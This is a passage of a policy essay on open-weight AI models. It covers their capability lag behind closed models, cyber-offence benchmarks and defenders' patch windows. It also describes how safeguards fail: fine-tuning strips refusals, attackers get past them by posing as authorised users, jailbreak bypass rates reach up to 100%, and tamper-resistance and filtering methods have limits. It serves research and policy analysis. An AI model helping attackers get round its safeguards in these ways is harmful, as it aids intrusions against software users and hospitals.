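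Kokotajlo replied that by then an "army of superintelligences" would probably find any terrorists who used an open model, and would know how to counter the organism if they released it. He stressed that he wasn't confident of this. His co-author Scott Alexander gives the underlying reason in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. The scenario assumes that open models trail the leading ones by a year or two, and that AI takes about as long to go from roughly human level to superintelligence. Open models would therefore still be fairly ordinary when the decisive events happen.

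The disagreement therefore depends on how the capability lag compares with the length of that final sprint. A lag of a few months, as in late 2026, makes Dickson's objection stronger than it was in 2025. But that lag is measured against models the public can use. Alexander expects companies to release few new models during the sprint, so their best systems could be much further ahead than outsiders could tell.

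Dickson's follow-up, *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks of Open Models* (2026), argues that Kokotajlo's answer amounts to worldwide surveillance of open-model users, which the scenario never mentions and no country could impose alone. He makes a similar complaint about *The Adolescence of Technology* by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, which never mentions open models in nearly 20,000 words. Several of the defences the essay proposes, such as training models to refuse, filtering dangerous answers and blocking abusive customers, depend on the developer keeping the weights private.

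In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, criticises the scenario for giving the leading AI godlike powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the land with factories by 2030, the second strongest should be able to fit buildings with air filters and sensors that detect new viruses. In his view, defence becomes hopeless only when one actor gets far ahead, so spreading the technology helps protect people. He wants societies to strengthen their defences rather than try to eliminate every threat.

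Buterin's argument is a serious answer to Bostrom because it offers a way to make the world less vulnerable without watching everyone. But it depends on defenders installing the filters, and he admits that many of his measures look unrealistic on a short timeline. It also depends on having several strong actors close behind the leader, which is different from giving everyone the weights. Buterin still wants to slow down superintelligent AI, and he doesn't think openness alone makes it good to speed up frontier development.

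### When does spreading a capability favour attackers?

The offence-defence balance describes whether the same tools help attackers more than defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publishing dangerous research helps attackers if they can use the knowledge and would not have obtained it otherwise. It is most helpful to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it themselves. Publishing a model's weights is especially useful to people who couldn't afford to train the model.

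Defenders also gain only if the knowledge is new to them. Beyond that, it has to prompt people to work on a fix, an effective fix has to be possible, and the fix has to reach everyone at risk at a bearable cost. These conditions vary enormously between fields:

- **Software flaws:** Programmers can often write a patch within weeks and send it out automatically, and attackers might well have found the flaw anyway. Publication after a warning to the maker often helps defenders.
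- **Master keys:** In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the system, lock by lock, all over the world.
- **Viruses:** A recipe for a pathogen does defenders little good if, as with HIV, they can't produce a vaccine.
- **Nuclear enrichment:** The design of a centrifuge helps a country make a bomb, but does not help its neighbour build a better shelter.

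Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. AI misuse often exploits social habits, which are hard to patch. Criminals who faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone, for example, relied on people trusting a voice they know. The 2020 paper leaves out the wider benefits of openness, so it cannot be used to judge whether a given release is worthwhile overall.

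A strong AI model is also a more general tool than most discoveries, since it can both look for flaws and write the repairs. The security analyst Withers (2025) writes in *Tipping the Scales* that the net advantage in computer security "is not predetermined", but gives reasons why attackers may gain more. If the best AI is expensive to run, an attacker can aim it at one weak spot, while a defender has to pay to check everything. Attackers can also tolerate unreliable AI more easily, because a failed break-in does them little harm, while a defender's faulty AI may bring down the system it should protect.

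Closed weights carry risks too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of stolen model weights as of December 2025, but warned that AI data centres might not withstand the most sophisticated attackers. Insiders can also abuse a closed model. But a state that steals a model has good reason not to share it, so theft would usually give the weights to only a few more parties, whereas publishing them lets anyone get a copy.

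If the case for greater danger is right, the spread of models rules out one precaution, which is denying people access to models that are already public. Bostrom calls preventing the spread of dangerous information "at best a stopgap" for much the same reason. But the spread is also a reason to be more careful about the next model, because more people will have it soon after release and nobody will be able to correct a mistake.

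## How far behind the closed frontier are open models?

How soon outsiders get a new capability depends on the capability lag, the time between a closed model reaching some level and an open-weight model matching it. Estimates from 2026 range from about two to ten months. Much of the variation comes from using different tests and different rules for deciding when one model has caught up.

### How to measure a lag

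Researchers measure the lag by finding an open model's score on a test, or on an index that combines many tests. They then count the days between when a closed model first scored at least that high and when the open model reached that score.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open models lag at release, using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November 2026. By the same method, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 was 130, Kimi K3 was 95 and Amazon's Ergo was 175.

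By 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier, although the model hadn't changed. A model's lag grows by one day every day until a stronger open model replaces it, so measuring the lag at release makes open models look closer to the frontier than measuring it a month later.

These figures also show only how long ago closed models reached the level that open models have now matched, whereas anyone preparing for trouble wants to know when open models will match today's best closed model. On 3 December that was Claude Fable 5.2, with a score of 368. The 2026 forum post *how far behind are open models*, by the people who run a private coding test called WeirdML, explains that only past lags can be measured so far. Using them as a forecast assumes that the next lag will be similar.

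### Why the estimates differ

The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a Capabilities Index. It also has a separate index for hacking ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used the hacking index for an estimate in October 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a test of visual reasoning about IKEA furniture. The US and UK governments have made their own measurements, in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

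| Source and date | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index, average since January 2023 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index, average for January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| *how far behind are open models*, 2026 | Nine public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *how far behind are open models*, 2026 | Eight private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general ability | About 6 months |
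| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | IKEA furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general index | 2 months at release, 3 by 3 December |

Epoch AI's four-month estimate uses a rule for catching up that is generous to open models. Test scores are noisy, so Epoch recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the scores, and counted an open model as level with a closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of those runs. Epoch reports that the lag would be six months if the open model's best estimate had to be strictly higher. A rough check supports the longer figure. The best open models were 8 points below the frontier on average, and Epoch found that the frontier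 had been rising by 14 points a year since September 2024, which makes the gap about seven months of progress.

The increase in the estimated lag from three months to four may not mean much. The 90% interval around the earlier figure ran from 1.1 to 5.3 months, and Epoch changed its averaging method between the two estimates.

A larger difference comes from whether developers could have seen the questions. The forum post found the lag almost twice as long on private benchmarks as on public ones, which anyone can train on, deliberately or by accident. Hosting is another possible explanation. People who run private tests often use outside hosting companies to keep the questions from the model's developer, and a badly configured host can make an open model perform worse than it should.

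CAISI avoided that problem by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers and still found the same pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, a public test of fixing software bugs, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On CAISI's unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, the scores were 42% and 78%. The private test may simply be harder, which leaves more room for a gap to show. On one set of school competition problems, for instance, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%, so that test is almost useless for measuring the gap between them.

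CAISI combined its results with a method from the study of school examinations. It gives each model i an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, which here come from 35 models and 15 benchmarks. A 400-point gain on CAISI's scale multiplies the odds of success by ten, so a model that solves a task half the time would solve it about 91% of the time after that gain. The method lets researchers compare models that took different tests. But it gives each model a single ability score across all tasks, so it can't show that a model does well on familiar tests and badly on new ones.

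A general index can understate how far a model lags in a particular skill. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's general index, but it scored 32.2% in a joint British and American hacking test where the top US models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. A lag in one skill can also be deliberate. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported that Moonshot reduced that model's ability to write working attacks before releasing it.

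### The British hacking study

AISI's July study used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or breaking a piece of cryptography. A technical person with little security experience could do 18 of them, while eight would normally need an expert with at least ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task.

GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model from another Chinese company, matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

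The second kind of test was a simulated attack on a company network with about 20 machines. The attacker has to complete 32 steps in order, which AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been a frontier model for hacking.

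AISI put the overall lag at four to seven months, down from the six to ten it had measured for open models released between January and September 2025. The forum post instead found that the gap had grown since DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025. Both may be right, since the post covers mathematics, reasoning and coding, while AISI tested only hacking.

AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has only a few such simulations and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. The simulated networks also had no defenders trying to stop the attack. On 8 December, AISI reported a test on three new networks with stronger defences. In AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the open model matched a closed model from June, about five months before Moonshot published the open model's weights.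 AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held" while the hacking ability of freely available models had risen.

Barry's figure of six to seven months looks longer, perhaps partly because of its starting point. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe it as counting back from October, but GLM-5.3 came out in mid-August. Counted from the model's release, the lag would be four or five months, well inside the British range.

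The open models were also cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI found these costs:

| | Closed model | Open model |
|---|---|---|
| One full attempt at the network attack | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: $46; DeepSeek V4-Pro: $1.19 |
| One short task that both models always solve | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| One short task that both models always solve | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $0.28 |

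An attacker could run DeepSeek V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. The extra attempts help a lot if the model sometimes succeeds by luck, but very little if it gets stuck at the same step every time. An attacker who wants to avoid the developer's own service would have to rent chips or find another host, and might pay more.

### What the figures leave out

All these lags compare open models with closed models that outsiders could test. Raschka notes that the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and Epoch gives this as one reason its own estimate may be too short. If a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, the lag behind the best existing model is three months longer than the published figure. A CAISI test of writing attacks on the software inside the Chrome browser gives some idea of the difference. GLM-5.2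 scored 21%, the best generally available closed model scored 41%, and the restricted Mythos Preview scored 57%. Leaving out private models matters most for loss of control, because it could begin inside a laboratory.

Short tests also hide differences in reliability. A model that gets each step of a job right 99% of the time looks almost the same on a single step as one that does so 97% of the time. Over 32 steps in a row, the first gets every step right about 72% of the time and the second about 38%. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Nathan Lambert writes that closed models tend to be more robust and more useful than open models with similar scores. The forum post also suggests that the gap is larger on real work than on any benchmark, though it labels this as speculation.

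Tests can also underestimate an open model, because attackers with time and a motive might get more out of it than testers do. AISI made no special effort to improve the open models' results and thinks it slightly underestimated the models' abilities. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower on mathematics tests without a prompt that Z.ai had recommended, and it did not test a version with the refusals removed.

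Matching the frontier with Kimi K3.1 Pro still takes a server full of specialised chips. Epoch found in August 2025 that models that fit on a consumer graphics card lagged the frontier by a year or less. So a capability reaches small companies and organised criminals within months of first appearing, and it may reach people with a good gaming computer in well under two years.

### Why the lag is short, and what could lengthen it

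The lag looks surprisingly short given Epoch's estimates of the computing power used in training. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train Kimi K2.5, and that OpenAI used perhaps 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, about eleven times as many, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. Yet Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on the general index, against GPT-5's 150. Lambert is also surprised that closed models have not pulled further ahead, given how much more computing power their developers have.

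One explanation is that catching up costs less than leading. The first company to reach a level of capability has to pay for the experiments that fail. Its rivals then know that level is reachable, and often know roughly how to reach it, because researchers publish methods and move between companies. Open-weight developers also help one another by publishing a good deal about how their own models work.

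Distillation can shorten the work further. Once a closed model is on sale, a rival can collect its answers and train on them as worked examples. The rival can't start before then and needs time for both steps, so distillation alone should leave a follower somewhat behind. Outsiders can't easily tell how much distillation contributes, since a company that relies on it has little reason to say so.

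Developers have also learned to get much more out of a model they already have. The first and most expensive stage of training teaches a model to predict enormous amounts of text. Post-training then improves the model with examples and with practice on tasks that a computer can mark. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro from K3 this way. GLM-5.3 has the same base as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes "every gain" to post-training, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*. A developer that skips the first stage can release a stronger model within two or three months.

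Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* offers a simpler explanation for Z.ai's success: the company is very good at its job and has been building this line of models for longer than almost anyone.

Computing power could still lengthen the lag. The United States has received 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 and China about 10%, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The US advantage has mattered less than Lambert expected, but it may matter more because post-training needs increasing amounts of computing power. Governments can affect the lag through rules on chips and distillation. Lambert also thinks closed laboratories could pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users, most of which the publisher of a downloaded model doesn't see.

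AI-assisted research might have a larger effect. If a company's best model speeds up its own research, developers of open models get similar help only after the lag has passed. If progress at the frontier accelerates, the same lag means a bigger difference in ability. At 14 index points a year, a four-month lag is a gap of about 5 points, and at twice that speed it is more than 9. Bogaart and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored above what the earlier trend would have predicted. This may be a sign of acceleration, but it doesn't prove that AI-assisted research caused it.

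The lag also depends on whether developers choose to publish their weights. Meta once led in open models with Llama, but Epoch lists Meta's April 2026 model, Muse Spark, as available only through Meta's own service. Alibaba has also kept some of its Qwen models closed. If Moonshot and Z.ai kept their models closed too, the lag could grow by a year even if no developer fell behind technically.

### How much time defenders have

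AISI cares about the lag because it gives defenders a preparation window. People with access to the best closed models can use them to find and repair weaknesses before everyone else has a similar model. Whether the window is long enough depends on a simple sum:

spare time = lag − (time to find flaws + time to fix them + time to install the fixes).

The repair times below are invented, but the lags are not. The shortest lag, 64 days, is Kimi K3.1 Pro's on the general index. The second, 150 days, is near the middle of AISI's range for hacking. The longest, 211 days, runs from Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April to the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November. It assumes that a model that matches Mythos 5 also matches its predecessor.

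| Days to find, fix and install | Spare days, 64-day lag | Spare days, 150-day lag | Spare days, 211-day lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser that updates itself: 45 + 15 + 15 = 75 | −11 | 75 | 136 |
| Company servers: 45 + 30 + 60 = 135 | −71 | 15 | 76 |
| Hospital equipment: 45 + 60 + 180 = 285 | −221 | −135 | −74 |

A negative number means that attackers have the capability before the repair is in place. With these figures, the browser is usually repaired in time, but the hospital never is. The company would lose its margin if the lag were two or three weeks shorter than 150 days. Anyone who plans around an average lag should expect to be late fairly often, since some open models arrive sooner.

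The calculation also holds only if defenders start on the day the closed model appears. The organisations Anthropic chose for early access to Mythos Preview could do that. A software maker that had to wait two months for a comparable model would lose two months of its window.

Publishing a fix can also reveal the flaw, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions of the program to work out what was wrong. AI makes this much easier. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. For such flaws, the important delay is the time between publishing the fix and installing it, however far behind open models are. Most of the hospital's delay falls in that period, so installing fixes faster, or taking the equipment off the network until they are installed,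 would protect it more than if open models lagged by another month.

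## Can safeguards survive once the weights are public?

A lag of a few months would matter less if published models refused to help attackers and kept refusing. Closed services use several safeguards against harmful use, but most of them run separately from the model on the developer's machines, so a person who downloads the weights gets only the safeguards built into the weights.

| Safeguard | Closed model | Open model on a hosting service | Downloaded copy |
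|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Customers can only try to talk their way past them | The same, unless the host serves an altered copy | Anyone with the file can remove them |
| Filters on requests and answers | The developer runs them | The host may run them | Only if the user installs them |
| Monitoring | The developer can watch for misuse | The host can watch for misuse | Nobody but the user sees anything |
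| Account bans | The developer can cut a customer off | The host can, but the customer can go elsewhere | None |
| Repairs when a new trick appears | Reach every customer at once | Reach that host's customers | Reach users who choose to install them |
| Withdrawal | Possible | Possible for that host only | Impossible |
| Knowledge left out in training | Stays out | Stays out | Stays out until someone supplies it |

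eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* points out that a company running its own copy of the model has to manage access, logging and monitoring itself. For a law-abiding company, running its own copy therefore mostly means extra work, which an attacker can skip.

Safeguards on closed models can be bypassed too. The nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (prompts that defeat refusals across many subjects) for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. But xAI and Google can repair their models once they know about a jailbreak.

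### Why refusals are easy to remove

A language model gets most of its knowledge from the first stage of training. Developers teach it to refuse requests later, in a much shorter stage called fine-tuning, which changes how the model uses its knowledge but leaves most of that knowledge in place. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, quote earlier research that describes fine-tuning as adding a thin "wrapper" around abilities the model still has.

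Anyone who has the weights can train the model a little further and undo the refusals. They don't have to teach it any chemistry or programming, which would be the expensive part. Most users don't even have to do this much, because people share altered copies. Casper, in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk from late 2025, said that a quick search of Hugging Face turned up some 7,000 models that people had deliberately stripped of safeguards. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss had hundreds of such versions within months of its release, according to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*

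### How well GLM's refusals held up

Published tests of Z.ai's GLM models mostly measure whether a user can get harmful help through prompts alone, without changing the weights. The nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 a series of offensive hacking tasks and biology tasks with both beneficial and harmful uses, and the model refused none of them. According to The Next Web, Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. Such frequent refusals are safer, but they would also frustrate a security engineer with legitimate reasons for asking.

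CAISI got more mixed results with the same model, GLM-5.2. The model refused most of 30 hacking requests that had an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose. Even with the most effective of the 30 public jailbreaks CAISI tried on it, it complied with only a small share of the requests, and the jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed. But it never refused on ten longer tasks that gave it up to 300 turns to build a working attack on known flaws. On sensitive biology questions, it complied less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. CAISI scored those answers for compliance and detail but did not check whether they were correct.

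The simplest explanation for both sets of results is that GLM-5.2 reacts to stated intent. It refuses when a user announces a crime but helps when the same work looks like an ordinary technical job, and a competent attacker has no reason to announce a crime. The hacker in Addis Ababa got past closed models in much the same way, by claiming to have permission. Because those models were closed, though, OpenAI and Anthropic could at least have noticed the pattern over 1,000 sessions and closed his accounts.

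In September 2026, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the safeguards of GLM-5.2's successor in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same techniques never worked on safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells Claude in competition with Z.ai's models and so has an interest in the result. The result is still believable because it fits what SaferAI and CAISI found with GLM-5.2. But "safeguarded" presumably includes the filters around Claude, in which case the test compared one company's whole service with another company's model alone.

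CAISI's comparison has the same feature. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters Z.ai may use, and ran the American models with their filters on. This is the right comparison for someone worried about attackers, who can also download the weights, but it is weak evidence of how carefully Z.ai guards its own service.

None of these figures measures the worst case. CAISI calls its results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2, because it did not test a version with the refusals removed. A refusal rate of 36% or even 90% on the original model mainly affects people who don't bother to find an altered copy. Refusals may stop some impulsive or unskilled people, but not an organised group.

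Some safety training survives release because users want to keep it. For example, the owner of a downloaded model has good reason to keep training that helps it resist hijacking by malicious emails or documents. CAISI also tested GLM-5.2 against such attacks while the model was working for an honest user. None of the public attacks succeeded, but CAISI's searches for new attacks succeeded sooner against GLM-5.2 than against the American models.

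### Training a model to resist tampering

Researchers have tried to make refusals harder to remove by attacking the model during training and adjusting the weights until the attack fails. These methods have worked poorly. Casper, who has worked on them, says the best usually withstand a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning, or "maybe a couple hundred at best". A step is one adjustment of the weights based on a small batch of examples.

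TAR, a well-known method, has had particular trouble. O'Brien and colleagues left it out of their comparison because it was resource-intensive and delicate, and because two earlier studies had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly, made the model less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities.

They tested another method, called circuit breaking, which trains the model so that dangerous material sets off internal activity unrelated to what it would normally set off. This scrambles the model's processing of that material. Circuit breaking worked about as well as their own method against clever prompts, but the protection soon wore off even when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text.

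### Leaving the knowledge out

If fine-tuning can so easily uncover knowledge that is still in the model, a developer might do better never to put it there. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by removing text about dangerous biology from the training data. Their filter had two stages:

1. A program looked for words from a list that another AI model had drawn up from 24,453 scientific papers. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two of these words and went straight into the training set.
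2. A small classifier, trained on nearly 200,000 labelled documents, read the rest and threw out those that looked dangerous.

The second filtering stage took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped that stage and discarded every document the word list had caught, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training.

The researchers then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (fragments of text). They measured the result with a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. The questions were easy to game, since always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, against 25% for random guessing. So the researchers dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone,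 and added a version of the test that hid the options.

The filtered models, trained on data with text about dangerous topics removed, did much worse on those topics than an unfiltered model and about as well on everything else. They remained substantially resistant after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed, more than ten times what earlier methods had withstood.

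O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps "is not a very large amount". Their attack took about 17 hours on two H200 chips. This would cost about $70 at the $2 an hour that Hyperstack charged for each H100, a slightly older chip. Anyone able to run 100 steps can run thousands more, so a lack of computing power won't stop them.

The researchers hope that a shortage of good material will keep attackers from restoring what filtering removed. The test questions and the related collection of papers, a harmless substitute for such material, cost over $200,000 by their makers' account, and truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble. If the shortage does hold attackers back, filtering would defeat an amateur who needs the model's expertise, but would do much less against experts who have their own. Nobody yet knows how much material an attacker would need.

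Filtering also seems to work only against some dangers. When other teams filtered out toxic text, their models were sometimes easier to trick. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering can remove precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to go along with harmful requests. They also tried teaching a model false biology, but this often raised its score on the dangerous questions.

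Hacking is probably harder to filter out of training data than virology because it overlaps so much with ordinary programming. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find software flaws, but according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, it did not mean to make the model so much better at exploiting them. That skill came from practice on tasks after the main stage of training. Filtering the original text would not have prevented this without also making the model a worse programmer.

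### Storing the knowledge in a removable part

When a developer filters its training data, customers with good reasons to use the removed knowledge, such as vaccine researchers, lose it too, unless the developer pays to train a second model. In July 2026, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues from AE Studio and Anthropic described a possible way around this, a method called GRAM, in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*.

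GRAM adds a few small modules to each layer of the network, one for each sensitive subject. With four subjects, a layer that receives the numbers x produces

core(x) + m₁·module₁(x) + m₂·module₂(x) + m₃·module₃(x) + m₄·module₄(x),

where each m is 1 if that module is switched on and 0 if it is off. When the model trains on a virology paper, the core and the virology module both help to predict the text. The virology module always learns from the paper, but the core learns only part of the time (half the time in the main experiment). Most of the specialist knowledge therefore ends up in the module, and deleting the module removes it. Four modules give 2⁴ = 16 possible versions of the model from one training run.

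To measure what was left, Roland and colleagues scored GRAM on each subject by how far through training an ordinary model had been when it predicted that subject equally well. On a set of children's stories, GRAM scored 0.95 on topics it was meant to keep. On one deleted topic it scored 0.61, while a model that had never seen the topic scored 0.65. Both scores are fairly high because knowing English helps a great deal in predicting a children's story, even on an unfamiliar topic. The gap between kept and deleted subjects widened as model size increased from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

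GRAM did better than filtering when labels were missing. Developers can't expect to spot every dangerous document among hundreds of millions, so Roland and colleagues removed half the labels. Filtered models then scored 0.85 on the subjects they weren't supposed to know, compared with 0.60 for GRAM. This is probably because a module that already specialises in virology also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled virology papers.

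Roland and colleagues suggest that a developer could delete the sensitive modules and publish the rest. According to a press release from AE Studio, Dario Amodei called modular training promising for open weights in Anthropic's position statement of 27 July. This approach might also suit developers commercially, since they could publish the reduced model and sell the full one to vetted customers. But they would have to keep the deleted modules secret indefinitely. In the 800-million-parameter test model, each module was only about 6% the size of the whole. If one leaked, anyone could add it back to the published core.

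The evidence for GRAM is also much thinner than for filtering. The simulated attacker fine-tuned on about half a million tokens, roughly 600 times fewer than in *Deep Ignorance*, and Roland and colleagues expect partial recovery with more data. Their largest model was less than a five-hundredth the size of Kimi K3. For cybersecurity, they measured how well the model predicted research papers, which may be a poor guide to whether it can break into a computer. They also don't know whether later training would bring the missing abilities back. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company has not used GRAM in any production model and isn't sure it ever will.

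Both filtering and GRAM did clearly better than trying to make a finished model forget. Roland and colleagues tested one such "unlearning" method, and a little fine-tuning reversed most of its effect. Moonshot reportedly reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write attacks before releasing it. If Moonshot did this after the main training, other people can probably restore much of that ability.

### Supplying what is missing

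A model can still use information that was filtered out of its training data if that information is supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and gave the models the relevant summary with each question. The filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, because it interferes with how the model handles such material wherever it comes from. But when the researchers combined fine-tuning with the supplied text, every defence they tested failed.

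How much this matters depends on what the attacker has to supply. O'Brien and colleagues note that a model adds little if a person could find the dangerous fact with a search engine. This is fair for single facts, but less reassuring for a strong model that can read hundreds of papers and work out something that none of them states.

A reader raised roughly this objection in the comments on the GRAM developers' forum post about the method. The developers replied that a closed model's developer could monitor users' inputs, and that rederiving everything takes a model more computing power than recalling it. Only the second point applies to a downloaded copy, and it weakens as computing gets cheaper.

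### Z.ai's two-week delay

Even if a model's safeguards won't last once its weights are public, its developer can choose when to release the weights. On 14 August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. In the meantime it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Other customers could use the model through Z.ai's service.

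*China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a researcher at Concordia AI said they knew of no Chinese laboratory that had previously justified such a delay publicly on safety grounds. The delay was a real change for Z.ai, which had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2.

For those two weeks, people could use GLM-5.3 only with Z.ai's protections in place. According to Baptista and Chen of Reuters, these were screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to reject malicious tasks. Only the last is built into the weights. Whatever Z.ai learned about screening and monitoring during the delay could improve its own service but not a downloaded copy. Anthropic's bypass figures suggest that the trained refusals were still weak a month after the delay ended.

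The two-week delay could do more for people repairing software. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai also published a ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel, an average of nine per project. Two weeks might be enough for a well-staffed team to fix nine flaws, or for a browser to install a fix that already exists, but it is far too short for a hospital that needs months to update its equipment. It adds about a tenth at most to the four-to-seven-month lag that AISI measured for hacking.

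A delay can also be useful if the developer uses it to decide whether to publish at all. OpenAI did something like this in July 2025, when it postponed gpt-oss for extra safety testing. It fine-tuned the model for malicious tasks, which is the right test for a model that strangers will be able to alter. It published the weights after concluding that gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous than models already available. Özcan and colleagues object that nobody outside the company oversaw the decision, and that the comparison shifts with every new release. Z.ai, by contrast, had announced roughly when it would publish before the testing was finished, which suggests that it didn't expect the results to change its decision.

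A single developer's delay also does little if others have similar models ready. Within weeks of gpt-oss's release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests.

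## What has happened in cybersecurity since strong models became downloadable?

Z.ai's two-week delay ended in late August 2026, and anyone could then download GLM-5.3, a model that its own developer had thought risky enough to hold back. Several people had said months earlier what they expected to happen once a model like that was released. The year therefore makes a rough natural experiment, since people can compare what happened before and after a change that nobody arranged for research. The comparison is rough because closed models also got better at hacking, and defenders spent the summer using them to repair software.

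### What people predicted in April

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, it wrote that abilities like the model's would soon spread, perhaps to people with no commitment to using them safely, and that the fallout "could be severe". Two days later the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that anyone attacking with Mythos would have plenty of zero-day exploits for nearly every program in existence, and added, "It would be chaos." A zero-day exploit is a way to break into a system using a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. On 10 April Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, said that if criminals or hostile states got the model, "it would be an actual disaster". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, collected these passages in October as examples of how people had talked, and thought Mowshowitz's was the most reasonable.

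None of the three gave a date or said how much damage would count as severe, chaotic or disastrous, so it is hard to tell when events have proved them wrong. In *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, Chmura (2026) made a forecast that is easier to check. She expected attackers to make more use of known but unrepaired flaws in popular software "over the next months", which would raise the risk of large disruptions and data thefts.

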